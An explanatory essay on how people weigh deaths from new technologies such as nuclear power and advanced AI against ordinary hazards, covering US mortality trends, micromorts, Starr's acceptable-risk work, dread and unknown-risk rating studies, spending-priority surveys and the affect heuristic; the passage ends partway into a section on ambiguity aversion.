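# How people weigh death from new technologies against ordinary hazards, and what that means for advanced AI

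## What do people die of, and how much of it comes from technology?

Psychologists, economists and safety regulators have studied how people weigh one cause of death against another since about 1970, and they keep finding that the number of deaths explains only part of people's judgments. An ordinary hazard is a long-familiar cause of death, such as heart disease, infection, falls or road crashes. A novel hazard is new enough to have little or no record of past deaths. It is usually a technology, such as nuclear power in the 1950s, genetically engineered microbes in the 1970s or advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now. People often want far more protection from a novel hazard than from an ordinary one that kills many more of them, and governments often regulate accordingly. Some researchers regard this as a mistake that leads to more deaths. Others think it is reasonable, because a clean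 record so far is weak evidence about a technology that could one day kill millions. Both groups use the same mortality statistics and the same few units.

### Units for small chances of death

A mortality risk is the chance of dying from a given cause in a given period. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports that 3,094,593 people died in the country in 2025, and its age tables imply a population of about 342 million. That is 905 deaths per 100,000 people, so an American picked at random had a little under a 1 in 100 chance of dying that year. The rate varied widely with age, from 14 per 100,000 for children aged 5 to 14 to 12,788 for people aged 85 and over.

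Most single hazards carry much smaller chances than these, so analysts also use the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. The average American's death rate of 905 per 100,000 a year is about 25 micromorts a day, compared with 0.4 for a child aged 5 to 14 and 350 for someone over 85. *Appendix B Tables List*, a set of older American risk figures on the website of the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman, puts deaths from falls at about 60 per million people a year, or 60 micromorts a year. It also warns that using the table to compare risks "can damage your credibility", since audiences care about more than the number of deaths, including the qualities that rating studies call dread risk and unknown risk.

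Economists put a monetary value on such chances with the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total a group will pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Suppose a safety measure would cut a risk by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, and each would pay 50 dollars for it. The measure prevents 100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 expected death, and the group would pay 5 million dollars in total, so the VSL is 5 million dollars. Dividing one person's payment by their risk reduction gives the same answer (50 ÷ 0.00001). Since that reduction is 10 micromorts, each person would pay 5 dollars per micromort.

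The value of a statistical life (VSL) describes what people will pay for small changes to a risk they already run. It is not the price of a particular person's life, because no one knows whose death a safety measure will prevent. Someone who pays 50 dollars to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death may be unable to pay at the same rate, 500,000 dollars, to remove a 1 in 10 chance, and would probably refuse 500,000 dollars to accept that risk. The VSL becomes a poor guide as the risk grows, which matters for any hazard that could kill a large share of humanity at once.

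### Causes of death since 1900

In 1900 the three leading causes of death in the United States were infections: pneumonia and influenza, then tuberculosis, then diarrhoea and enteritis (inflammation of the gut). Together they made up 31 per cent of all deaths, while heart disease and cancer made up 12 per cent. By 2025 heart disease and cancer made up 43 per cent. *Deaths and Death Rates for Leading Causes of Death*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), puts the total death rate in 1900 at 1,719 per 100,000 people, nearly twice the 2025 rate. The 1900 figures cover only the ten states and the District of Columbia that then registered deaths. These held about 40 per cent of the population and were not a random sample of the country.

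The table below compares CDC's death rates for 1900 with 2025 rates calculated from the death counts and population in Ahmad and colleagues. The later tuberculosis figure and both road figures come from *Death Rates by Cause of Death, 1900–2001*, a series on Virginia Commonwealth University's website.

| Cause of death | Deaths per 100,000 in 1900 | Deaths per 100,000 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia and influenza | 202 | 17 |
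| Tuberculosis | 194 | 0.3 (2001) |
| Heart disease | 137 | 203 |
| Cancer | 64 | 182 |
| All accidents | 72 | 54 |
| Road crashes | 1.8 (1910) | 15.4 (2001) |
| All causes | 1,719 | 905 |

Much of the apparent rise in heart disease and cancer comes from people living long enough to get them. These are crude rates, meaning deaths divided by population. An age-adjusted rate estimates what the death rate would be if the mix of ages stayed fixed. For heart disease in 2024, Xu, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality in the United States, 2024*, give an age-adjusted rate of 157.6, while dividing deaths by population gives about 201. Hahn, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Trends in Mortality Among Females in the United States, 1900–2010*, tracked age-adjusted rates for American women. Heart disease nearly doubled by 1950 and then fell by 71 per cent. Cancer peaked in 1940 and then fell by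 23 per cent. The rate for all causes dropped from 2,410 to 635.

Road crashes are the clearest case of a technology adding a new way to die. The rate went from 1.8 per 100,000 in 1910 to 26.7 in 1930, stood at about the same level in 1970, and had dropped to 15.4 by 2001. Americans drove almost six times as many miles per head in 2000 as in 1930, so the risk per mile fell roughly tenfold. Over the same century other accidents, such as drownings, burns and railway injuries, became rarer, and the overall accident rate in 2025 was a quarter below that of 1900. It would be lower still if the modern category did not include drug overdoses. (The 2025 accident count will probably rise, since injury deaths reach the statisticians late.)

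The epidemiologist Abdel Omran named this change the epidemiological transition in 1971. He studied Britain, Japan, Ceylon and Chile and described three phases, which *Epidemiological transition and double burden of diseases in low-income countries* lists as the "age of pestilence and famine", the "age of receding pandemics" and the "age of degenerative and man-made diseases". Across these phases, infections recede and slow-developing illnesses such as heart disease and cancer take their place. The scheme fits Europe and North America well from about 1750 to the 1950s but fits other regions less well, and Omran added variants for countries where the change came faster or later. Santosa, Wall and colleagues (2014), in *The development and experience of epidemiological transition theory over four decades*, reviewed the research and found evidence both for and against the original theory. Later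 writers added a phase in which degenerative disease moves to ever older ages, and another for HIV/AIDS and other new infections. The American figures here follow the broad pattern, but they don't prove that every country must.

### Has death moved from nature to technology?

Eight of the ten leading causes of death in 2024 were diseases, and the other two, accidents and suicide, together made up 8 per cent of deaths. Death certificates therefore give little support to the idea, which the phrase "man-made diseases" could suggest, that technology has replaced nature as the cause of people's deaths.

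Technology can also contribute to deaths from disease. Cigarettes are mass-produced, and the age-adjusted death rate from respiratory cancers among American women rose from 6.9 per 100,000 in 1950 to 38.8 in 2010, some decades after women took up smoking in large numbers. Any count of technological deaths therefore depends on how much disease it attributes to products, pollution and workplaces. Harriss, Hohenemser and Kates made the best-known attempt in 1978. *Methods for Analyzing and Comparing Technological Hazards* (Hohenemser, Goble and colleagues, 1986) reports their result as 17 to 31 per cent of US deaths each year, counting any death "associated with undesired side effects of technology". That is a much looser standard than "caused by". Accidents of every kind account for only about 6 per cent of deaths, so most of the total must be illness in which technology plays a part, and the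 range is wide because that part is hard to measure. The same chapter estimates the productivity lost to technology-related illness, death and pollution at 3 to 6 per cent of national product, or 7 to 12 per cent when the cost of preventing and repairing the harm is included.

The closest recent figure comes from *Globally, About 1 in 4 Human Deaths Are Due to 'Environmental' Factors* (Berezow, 2016), an article for the advocacy group American Council on Science and Health. The article describes work with the World Health Organization that attributed about a quarter of deaths worldwide to environmental risks. This figure cannot update the 1978 range because it includes deaths from unsafe water, which are caused by a lack of technology.

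Technology has also prevented deaths. Hahn and colleagues cite research linking sanitation (clean drinking water, sewers and waste disposal) to almost half of the fall in death rates in major US cities between 1900 and 1940, and to three-quarters of the fall among infants. Most of the decline in deaths from the major infectious diseases came before antibiotics and mass immunisation. Better housing, more schooling and higher incomes also helped, though Hahn and colleagues call explanations of these trends "hypothetical and imprecise". Higher incomes are themselves partly a result of technology. Econlib, an online economics library, quotes the lawyer Peter Huber's estimate that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 per cent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from the workplace.

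At the 1900 death rate, the 2025 population would have lost about 5.9 million people in the year, but it lost 3.1 million. As a rough estimate, if the top of the 1978 range, 31 per cent, still holds, and all of those deaths are wholly due to technology and have been added since 1900, technology caused about 960,000 deaths in 2025. For the total to have still fallen to 3.1 million, about 3.7 million other deaths must have been prevented. Technology prevented more deaths than it caused if it accounts for more than a quarter of that 3.7 million, which is a low threshold given what sanitation alone seems to have done. The calculation also underestimates the deaths prevented, because the 2025 population is much older than that of 1900 and would have had a higher death rate under 1900 conditions.

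### Small chances of very large losses

The yearly averages leave out events that have not happened. Robert Kates, who had helped make the 1978 estimate, remarked in *Managing Technological Hazards* in the mid-1980s that people in industrial countries were growing less worried about everyday accidents and more worried about rare catastrophic ones. The shift had a real basis, because before 1945 no human tool could have killed a large share of humanity in a day.

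The length of human history limits how high the natural risk of extinction could have been. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). If μ were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so they rule out any higher rate with near certainty. If μ were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so they rule out rates above this with only modest confidence. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the 1 in 87,000 limit to about 1 in 870,000.

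Only a species that survived can do this calculation, so a long history might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if extinction were frequent, the few species lucky enough to develop science would mostly have done so quickly and would have short histories. In their simplest model of this bias, the ceiling changes by less than a factor of two. The ceiling fails only if science almost always takes a very long time to develop, which they find implausible, partly because some human groups in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread elsewhere. Mammal extinction rates and the frequency of large asteroid strikes also fall below the ceiling. The argument looks sound, though the risk analyst Seth Baum has objected that it leaves out how natural shocks might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation.

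Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that none of this applies to hazards our ancestors never faced, and that judging those "relies far more on speculation". As an illustration, they cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious upper limit for natural causes. Kennedy's odds were a guess, and the one-in-a-thousand figure is pure supposition.

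The best-known overall estimate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six. An existential catastrophe means extinction or any collapse from which humanity never recovers. Ord attributed most of the risk to advanced AI, and most of the rest to engineered pandemics and other man-made causes. The lowest upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes is about 1 in 8,700 per century, so Ord's figure is more than a thousand times larger. Specialists in global catastrophes surveyed in 2008 gave a similar figure, a 19 per cent chance of extinction before 2100, but this is weak support because both numbers are personal judgements from a small circle of people who study the subject.

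In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) conclude that human extinction would be hard to bring about by most single routes. They think nuclear war is unlikely to cause it directly. For engineered pathogens, Ord's estimate is 1 in 30 for the century, while another pair of researchers judged the likelihood "extremely low" without ruling it out. Estimates vary widely even where the physics is well understood. Before a particle collider opened in New York State, published estimates of the chance that it would destroy the Earth ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. Those analysts could draw on evidence from cosmic rays, which constantly produce more violent collisions without harm, but there is no comparable natural experiment for advanced AI.

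Still, the guesses matter because of their size. Spread evenly over a hundred years, Ord's one in six is about 182 per 100,000 a year, the same as the American death rate from cancer in 2025. The cancer rate is based on 622,832 death certificates, while Ord's figure is one careful person's opinion, offered only as the right order of magnitude, and some of the catastrophes it covers would leave people alive. But cancer kills mostly the old, and extinction would kill everyone. If Ord's figure is ten times too high, the risk would be about 17 per 100,000 a year, higher than the current death rate from all other causes combined among American children between 5 and 14. If it is a hundred times too high, the risk would be about 1.7, close to the death rate from motor vehicles in 1910.

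## Which hazards do people fear most, and which do they accept?

People can treat two hazards very differently even when both carry the same chance of death. Some researchers have looked for the reasons in accident records, assuming that people accept a risk they have lived with for decades. Others have asked people to rate hazards in surveys. The surveys have proved the better source, but studies of accident records came first and produced the field's most quoted number.

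### Acceptable risk from accident records

Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), published that number in the journal *Science* in 1969. Starr reasoned that a society finds, by trial and error, a tolerable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes. The death rate at which an established technology settles would then show what risk the public accepts for its benefits, and could guide decisions about newer technologies such as nuclear power. Economists call this inference from behaviour the method of revealed preferences. Starr stated that the method assumes accident records show consistent patterns and the preferences behind them last long enough to predict future choices.

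Starr measured risk in deaths per person per hour of exposure and benefit in dollars per person per year. For a voluntary activity, such as hunting or skiing, the benefit was what the average participant spent on it. For an involuntary one, such as living with an electricity supply, it was what the activity added to a person's income. Starr valued electricity at about 1,000 dollars a year, almost a quarter of American output per head, by estimating how much output would be lost without it.

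Starr plotted risk against benefit and concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. If a skier accepts one micromort for each hour on the slopes, Starr's ratio implies that the same person would tolerate only a thousandth of a micromort per hour from a nearby power station, or about 9 micromorts over a full year. Accepted risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit went with eight times the risk. In mining, Starr found that accident rates rose with roughly the cube of the hourly wage.

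Starr also proposed that people judge other risks against the death rate from disease. That rate was about one micromort per hour for the whole American population, close to the 25 micromorts a day that Americans faced from all causes in 2025. As cars became safer per hour of travel and more people used them, the risk of car travel fell to slightly below the disease rate and levelled off, which Starr took as a sign that people were making this comparison.

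### Objections to Starr's numbers

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg attacked the approach in the *Washington Post* in January 1970. Starr had estimated that a conventional power station caused four deaths a year per million kilowatts, and used this as a benchmark for nuclear power. He had also assumed that a nuclear accident would cause ten fatal cancers per million people. On those figures, one such accident every two and a half years near a million people would cause no more deaths than the conventional station (10 ÷ 4 = 2.5). Lederberg replied that nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500. At 500, matching the benchmark would take 125 years between accidents. The calculation also left out injury to foetuses and genetic mutation. A householder who worries about electrocution can pay for safer wiring, but Lederberg wrote, "I am not sure where I could emigrate" for safety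 from a nuclear accident.

Starr replied six days later in a letter (1970). He said he had described past behaviour, not recommended it as a standard. He had used the nuclear example to show that a station's owners, who need it to run for decades to recover their investment, would demand more safety than a comparison of death tolls would require. He added that deaths were only the first phase of a fuller study, and agreed that Lederberg's point about personal control bore on the difference between voluntary and involuntary risks. Starr was right about what his article had claimed, but readers did turn its results into rules. Five years later, in *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) complained that people seemed to regard the results as "quasi-laws" of human behaviour.

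Otway and Cohen refitted the lines to Starr's data by computer. Risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The gap between the two could stay at 1,000-fold only if the lines were parallel, but lines with such different slopes cross. On the refitted lines, the gap shrinks about 18-fold each time the benefit doubles (2^(6 − 1.8) ≈ 18), and beyond the crossing point people would accept more involuntary risk than voluntary.

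The sixth power is also hard to believe. Starr drew his line for involuntary risks through four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards, though many people would call driving voluntary. Natural hazards bring no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily, and Otway and Cohen had to drop it. The slope of a line through the remaining three changes a lot if the estimate for one of them changes, and those estimates can change a lot. For example, valuing electricity by the industry's sales gives at most 100 dollars per person a year, a tenth of Starr's figure.

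The mining pattern depended on treating the whole wage as payment for danger. After Otway and Cohen subtracted two dollars an hour for the ordinary work, accident risk rose in direct proportion to the remaining pay. Larger coal mines also paid more than small ones while having fewer accidents. As for the disease yardstick, Americans' disposable income roughly quadrupled while participation in motoring rose about sevenfold, so people may have taken to cars because they could afford them. More fundamentally, accident records show actual risks, but people act on the risks they perceive.

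Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control make a risk easier to accept, but they doubted that anyone could use this evidence to measure by how much. Rougher benchmarks have lasted better. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report for European food-safety regulators, cites evidence that an annual risk of one in a million causes little serious concern, while most people find one in a thousand or one in a hundred unacceptable. Many ordinary hazards lie between these levels, including falls, at about 60 deaths per million people a year in the older American figures.

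### Nine ratings and two factors

In a 1978 paper, "How Safe Is Safe Enough?", Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people directly about the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. The 76 participants came from the Oregon branch of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and included members' husbands. Some estimated each item's total benefit to society and others its risk of death. Each participant gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item 20 times as risky as the lowest scored 200.

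Everyone then judged whether each activity's current risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. Dividing the risk score by that number gives a score for acceptable risk. For example, if an activity had a risk score of 50 and had to be five times safer, its acceptable risk score would be 10.

Half of the judgements were that the activity should be safer, 40 per cent were that its risk was about right, and 10 per cent were that it could be riskier. This is a problem for Starr's method, which assumes that people accept current levels of risk. Current risk showed little relation to benefit, but acceptable risk rose with benefit. The correlation was 0.42 among participants who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). These results weakly support Starr's general idea that people tolerate somewhat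 more risk from things they find useful.

To learn what else mattered, Fischhoff and colleagues had participants rate each activity from 1 to 7 on nine qualities:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death is immediate or delayed
- how well exposed people understand the risk
- how well science understands it
- how far personal skill can control it
- whether it is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
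- whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

These ratings overlap. If people think scientists understand a risk poorly, for instance, they usually think exposed people understand it poorly too. Factor analysis finds how few separate dimensions could summarize the ratings. It starts with a table that has a row for each of the 30 activities and a column for each of the nine ratings, averaged over participants and rescaled so that every column varies by the same amount. The first factor is the weighted sum of the nine columns that spreads the activities as far apart as possible, with the overall size of the weights fixed. Each later factor is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The analyst stops when another factor would add little.

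A rating's loading on a factor is the correlation between the two. The share of the total variation that a factor captures is the sum of its nine squared loadings divided by nine. In 1978 the squared loadings added up to 5.30 for one factor (59 per cent of the variation) and 1.91 for another (21 per cent). Two scores for each activity therefore captured about 80 per cent of the variation in the nine ratings.

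Researchers name factors by looking at which ratings load heavily on them. In 1978, the larger factor was associated with risks that were new, involuntary and poorly understood, and researchers now call it unknown risk. The smaller factor, now called dread risk, was associated mostly with fatal consequences. These names fit the 1978 results imperfectly. Gut-level dread loaded slightly more heavily on the unknown factor (0.67) than on the dread factor (0.60), and lack of control loaded almost entirely on the unknown factor.

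"Perception of Risk", Slovic's 1987 article in *Science*, gives a tidier version based on later surveys. Dread risk covers lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, a feeling of dread and an unequal spread of risks and benefits. Unknown risk covers hazards that are unobservable, new, delayed in their effects and unfamiliar to science and to the people exposed. Slovic found that dread mattered most. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier members of the public thought the hazard was and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Risk assessment specialists' ratings instead followed the number of deaths per year. They ranked nuclear power 20th among the 30 activities, while the League members ranked it first.

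### The 1978 study repeated

In August 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber gave the 1978 questionnaire to 75 Americans recruited on Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). The 30 activities ranked in nearly the same order as in 1978, with correlations of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit, even though technology had changed over those 35 years and the participants were more varied. Both surveys rated handguns, nuclear power and smoking among the riskiest items, and electric power, vaccinations and antibiotics among the most beneficial.

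Views about what is acceptable had changed much more. The share of "should be safer" judgements fell from 50 to 26 per cent, while the share of judgements that the current risk was about right rose from 40 to 66 per cent. Fox-Glassman and Weber think this is probably mainly because many of the activities had become safer. For example, American smoking rates nearly halved between 1978 and 2011, and firearm deaths fell from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011. The other possibility is that the League members, a liberal and environmentally minded group, had stricter standards than most Americans to begin with. The two surveys are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

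The link between benefit and acceptable risk had also disappeared. The correlations were −0.12 and −0.19, too close to zero to indicate a relationship. Participants also no longer demanded more safety for riskier activities. The table gives average scores for some of the activities. The benefit scores come from the participants who rated benefits, and the other three columns from those who rated risks. A figure below 1 in the fourth column means that participants thought the activity could acceptably be riskier.

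| Activity | Benefit | Risk | Times safer it should be | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 26 | 77 | 1.1 | 67.7 |
| Nuclear power | 58 | 64 | 2.5 | 25.5 |
| Smoking | 13 | 56 | 1.0 | 59.0 |
| Motor vehicles | 60 | 50 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Surgery | 75 | 45 | 3.4 | 13.4 |
| Commercial aviation | 51 | 34 | 0.7 | 46.4 |
| Skiing | 21 | 29 | 12.1 | 2.4 |
| Vaccinations | 70 | 20 | 1.6 | 12.2 |

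Some of these answers probably don't reflect considered views, since few people who thought about it for long would want skiing to be 12 times safer and smoking left as it is. Participants in a pilot had found this part of the questionnaire difficult, and people agreed less on it than on risk or benefit. The correlation may therefore have disappeared as much because the question confused people as because Americans changed how they trade risk against benefit.

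The same two factors reappeared and together explained 84 per cent of the variation, with 47 per cent for unknown risk and 37 per cent for dread risk, a more even split than before. Lack of control now loaded mainly on the dread factor, as in Slovic's later surveys, while involuntary exposure loaded about equally on both. Nuclear power still scored highest on dread but ranked 10th out of 30 on the unknown factor, where it had once scored far above nearly everything else. Vaccinations had moved up on both factors. Participants thought scientists understood vaccine risks fairly well (2.68 on a scale where 1 means "known precisely") but that the people receiving vaccines did not (4.27), one of the wider gaps on the list.

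Together the two factors predicted 60 per cent of the variation in perceived risk and 21 per cent of the variation in acceptable risk. Dread raised perceived risk, as expected. The unknown factor lowered it by about as much, so the hazards people rated riskiest were dreaded and well understood, such as handguns. This seems to contradict the idea that people fear the unfamiliar, but when Fox-Glassman and Weber entered the nine ratings separately, newness raised perceived risk by about 14 points for each step towards "new", while poor understanding among exposed people lowered it. Neither result is secure, because it is hard to separate nine overlapping predictors with only 30 activities.

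The list of activities is also a poor test of novelty, because Fischhoff and colleagues drew it up in the 1970s and nothing on it was new by 2013. Participants rated nuclear power the newest item, at 3.73 on a scale where 7 means old. The items that scored high on the unknown factor were mostly ones such as food colouring and preservatives, which people understood poorly but did not expect to die from.

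### How much the two factors explain

Neither survey had enough participants for a statistical comparison of its factors with the other's, as Fox-Glassman and Weber acknowledge. A larger problem is that both analyses used average ratings. Averaging cancels out personal differences and makes whatever people share look stronger. Suppose a fifth of the variance in individual risk ratings comes from qualities of the hazard that everyone sees the same way, and the rest from personal quirks. Averaging the ratings of 75 people cuts the variance from quirks to a seventy-fifth. The shared part then accounts for about 95 per cent of the remaining variance (1 ÷ (1 + 4/75)), although each person's ratings are no more predictable than before.

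Around 2000, the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that dread and novelty explain only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk when researchers analyse individual answers. He also suspected that people dread a hazard partly because they already think it risky, in which case dread could not fully explain perceived risk. His criticism is consistent with the finding that the average person dreads nuclear power more than bicycles, but it means that dread and novelty are a weak guide to why one person fears nuclear power and a neighbour does not.

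Newer data support Sjöberg on this point. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, surveyed 382 people about 24 activities, including nine added to reflect current concerns such as global warming and fake news on the internet. The two factors appeared clearly in the averages but only modestly in individual answers. Individuals' ratings of risk and benefit were also very strongly inversely related, so people who thought an activity highly beneficial tended to think it safe. The earlier surveys could not have found this because each participant rated only risks or only benefits.

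The number of factors also depends on which hazards researchers include. In *Public health crisis as a stress test*, ratings of Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against them did not always form two factors. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatality always grouped together, but lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor half the time.

The widest test, reported in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024), used ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on the same nine qualities. The dominant component resembled dread and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. The next component captured barely more variation than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and poor understanding among exposed people were associated with the dread component at least as strongly as with any separate unknown factor. Across this many hazards,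 the unknown factor no longer forms a clear dimension of its own.

Together, the nine qualities still predicted about 82 per cent of the variation in average perceived risk for hazards not used to fit the model. Hussain and colleagues raised this to 91 per cent by adding data on which words people associate with each hazard, so the standard questionnaire misses some of what predicts perceived risk. Both figures may be high partly because the questions overlap, since people who find a hazard risky also tend to call it deadly and dreadful.

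### What people want the government to spend money on

Rating a hazard as risky is different from wanting something done about it. In *Priorities for Preventive Action* (2019), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman measured the two separately by surveying 3,000 Americans about 100 hazards. The list included all 69 causes that killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015, plus possible catastrophes such as nuclear war, asteroid collisions and AI. Each respondent saw 60 pairs of hazards and picked one from each pair in answer to questions such as which killed more Americans last year, or which the federal government should spend more on. A hazard's score on a question is the share of its pairings in which respondents picked it. Respondents had to choose between hazards, whereas a rating scale would have let them call everything a top priority.

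Respondents were well informed about which hazards kill more people. The correlation between perceived and actual deaths across the 100 hazards was 0.82, and the average respondent chose correctly in 72 per cent of pairs. They clearly did not believe, for example, that terrorism kills more Americans than cancer. Accuracy did not differ by party, gender or college degree. Respondents did make some large errors, ranking air pollution 63rd for deaths when it was 6th, and homicide 9th when it was 28th. The format measures only the order of hazards, so people may still misjudge how many times deadlier one is than another.

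Their spending priorities followed deaths only loosely, as the rankings in the supplement to *Priorities for Preventive Action* show. In the table, a rank of 1 is the highest of 100, and 83= means the hazard tied for last place on actual deaths.

| Hazard | Priority for spending | Perceived deaths | Actual deaths | Unfairness to victims | Government responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 32 |
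| Heart disease | 2 | 3 | 1 | 17 | 36 |
| Terrorism | 3 | 51 | 73 | 2 | 2 |
| Child abuse | 4 | 29 | 55 | 1 | 14 |
| Nuclear war | 21 | 98 | 83= | 11 | 1 |
| Smoking | 45 | 1 | 3 | 72 | 35 |
| Car accidents | 48 | 5 | 27 | 25 | 40 |
| Nuclear meltdowns | 49 | 94 | 83= | 29 | 9 |
| Artificial intelligence | 88 | 96 | 83= | 93 | 69 |
| Falls | 94 | 37 | 19 | 96 | 99 |

Perceived harm alone accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in priorities. Adding how unfair each hazard seemed to its victims and how much responsibility the government bore for it raised the figure to 83 per cent. In a model with all the measures, unfairness had a weight of 0.41, government responsibility 0.34, expected growth of the problem 0.18 and perceived harm only 0.11. The potential for a disastrous year had no clear effect in that model, but it did in a more detailed analysis of 39,810 individual choices. Democrats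 and Republicans disagreed sharply about some hazards (climate change ranked 6th for Democrats and 69th for Republicans), but both gave more weight to fairness and responsibility than to harm.

Respondents wanted the government to do more against terrorism than it already did. They might have favoured spending on terrorism because they thought existing spending kept the deaths low, so Friedman also asked where an extra billion dollars should go. The two sets of priorities had a correlation of 0.95.

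These results are correlations, and Friedman acknowledges that people may cite fairness to defend priorities they hold for other reasons. The qualities in the rating studies may also influence judgments of fairness. When Friedman asked another 500 people why a hazard was unfair, they tended to mention whether victims could control their exposure, whether somebody had inflicted the harm deliberately, and whether it caused extreme suffering. Control was one of the nine qualities in 1978, and the later surveys include it in dread risk. Dread may therefore influence priorities by affecting how unfair a hazard seems, which would make the two lines of research more compatible than they look.

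An earlier paper, *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* (Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther, 2000), reports a survey of 122 members of a professional society for risk analysis and 150 other people. Worry largely explained how much action each person wanted, and it depended heavily on how probable they thought the harm was. The society's members gave lower probabilities than the others. In Friedman's model, worry had no clear effect of its own once fairness and responsibility were included, though cancer, terrorism and heart disease were the top three hazards for both worry and spending. Some of the questions in the 2000 survey were also about what individuals should do for themselves, where their own chance of harm matters more than fairness or the duties of government.

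New technologies ranked low in Friedman's survey. AI came 88th in priority, nanotechnology 89th and high-energy physics experiments 95th, close to choking and bicycle accidents. The survey was done before chatbots were widely used, so AI's rank is weak evidence of current opinion. Still, novelty alone had not made people very concerned about these technologies. Nuclear meltdowns came 49th, though they tied with the three newer technologies for last on actual deaths. Respondents thought meltdowns were much more unfair to their victims than the newer technologies, and they held the government far more responsible for preventing them.

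## Why does a new or man-made hazard weigh more than an old or natural one?

Rating studies show which qualities of a hazard go along with fear, but they cannot show which qualities matter, because hazards such as nuclear power and falls differ in many ways at once. Experiments give better evidence by changing one feature of a hazard and keeping the harm the same. Researchers have tested the feeling a hazard arouses, uncertainty about its odds, human origin, lack of control, and betrayal by something meant to protect people. Some of the results are much firmer than others.

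### Judging by feeling

Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found an inverse link between people's ratings of risk and benefit. This is odd because a technology that was both dangerous and useless would soon disappear, so the riskier technologies still in use should, if anything, be more beneficial. Slovic and several colleagues proposed that people have a general good or bad feeling about a technology, such as nuclear power, and use that feeling to answer any question about it, including how risky it is and how much good it does. Psychologists call this mental shortcut the affect heuristic, where "affect" means a feeling of goodness or badness.

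If that is right, news about a technology's risk should also change people's view of its benefits. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues reported this effect in 2000, and Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10, read a short text on each technology, and rated everything again. Depending on the group, the texts described high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. The low-benefit text on natural gas, for instance, said that gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or refrigeration. The table gives the average change in the rating that the text did not address, such as the benefit rating after a text about risk.

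| Text described | Rating that might shift with it | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four results matched the predictions. The exception was that the low-benefit texts lowered people's ratings of the benefits but hardly changed their ratings of risk, and the same seems to be true of the data from 2000. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to news about risk, or may sense that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous.

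The spillover from risk to benefit has therefore been replicated, but feeling is only one possible explanation for it. Neither experiment showed that a change in feeling produced the change in ratings, and some people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad". *Judging dread* (Griffiths, 2015) gives another reason to doubt the feeling explanation. Griffiths asked 1,838 people from 28 countries questions about dread, some worded emotionally and some neutrally. Emotion mattered mainly for the questions on personal control and voluntary choice. It did not affect estimates of how severe the harm would be, and those estimates had much more influence on how bad people thought the consequences were. Griffiths concluded that dread is mostly an unemotional measure of severity.

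### Unknown odds

In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns of 100 balls. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The second holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Drawing a ball of the winning colour earns a prize. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn, whichever colour wins.

No set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring the first urn for red implies that the chance of drawing red from the second is below one half. Preferring it for black implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to one. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

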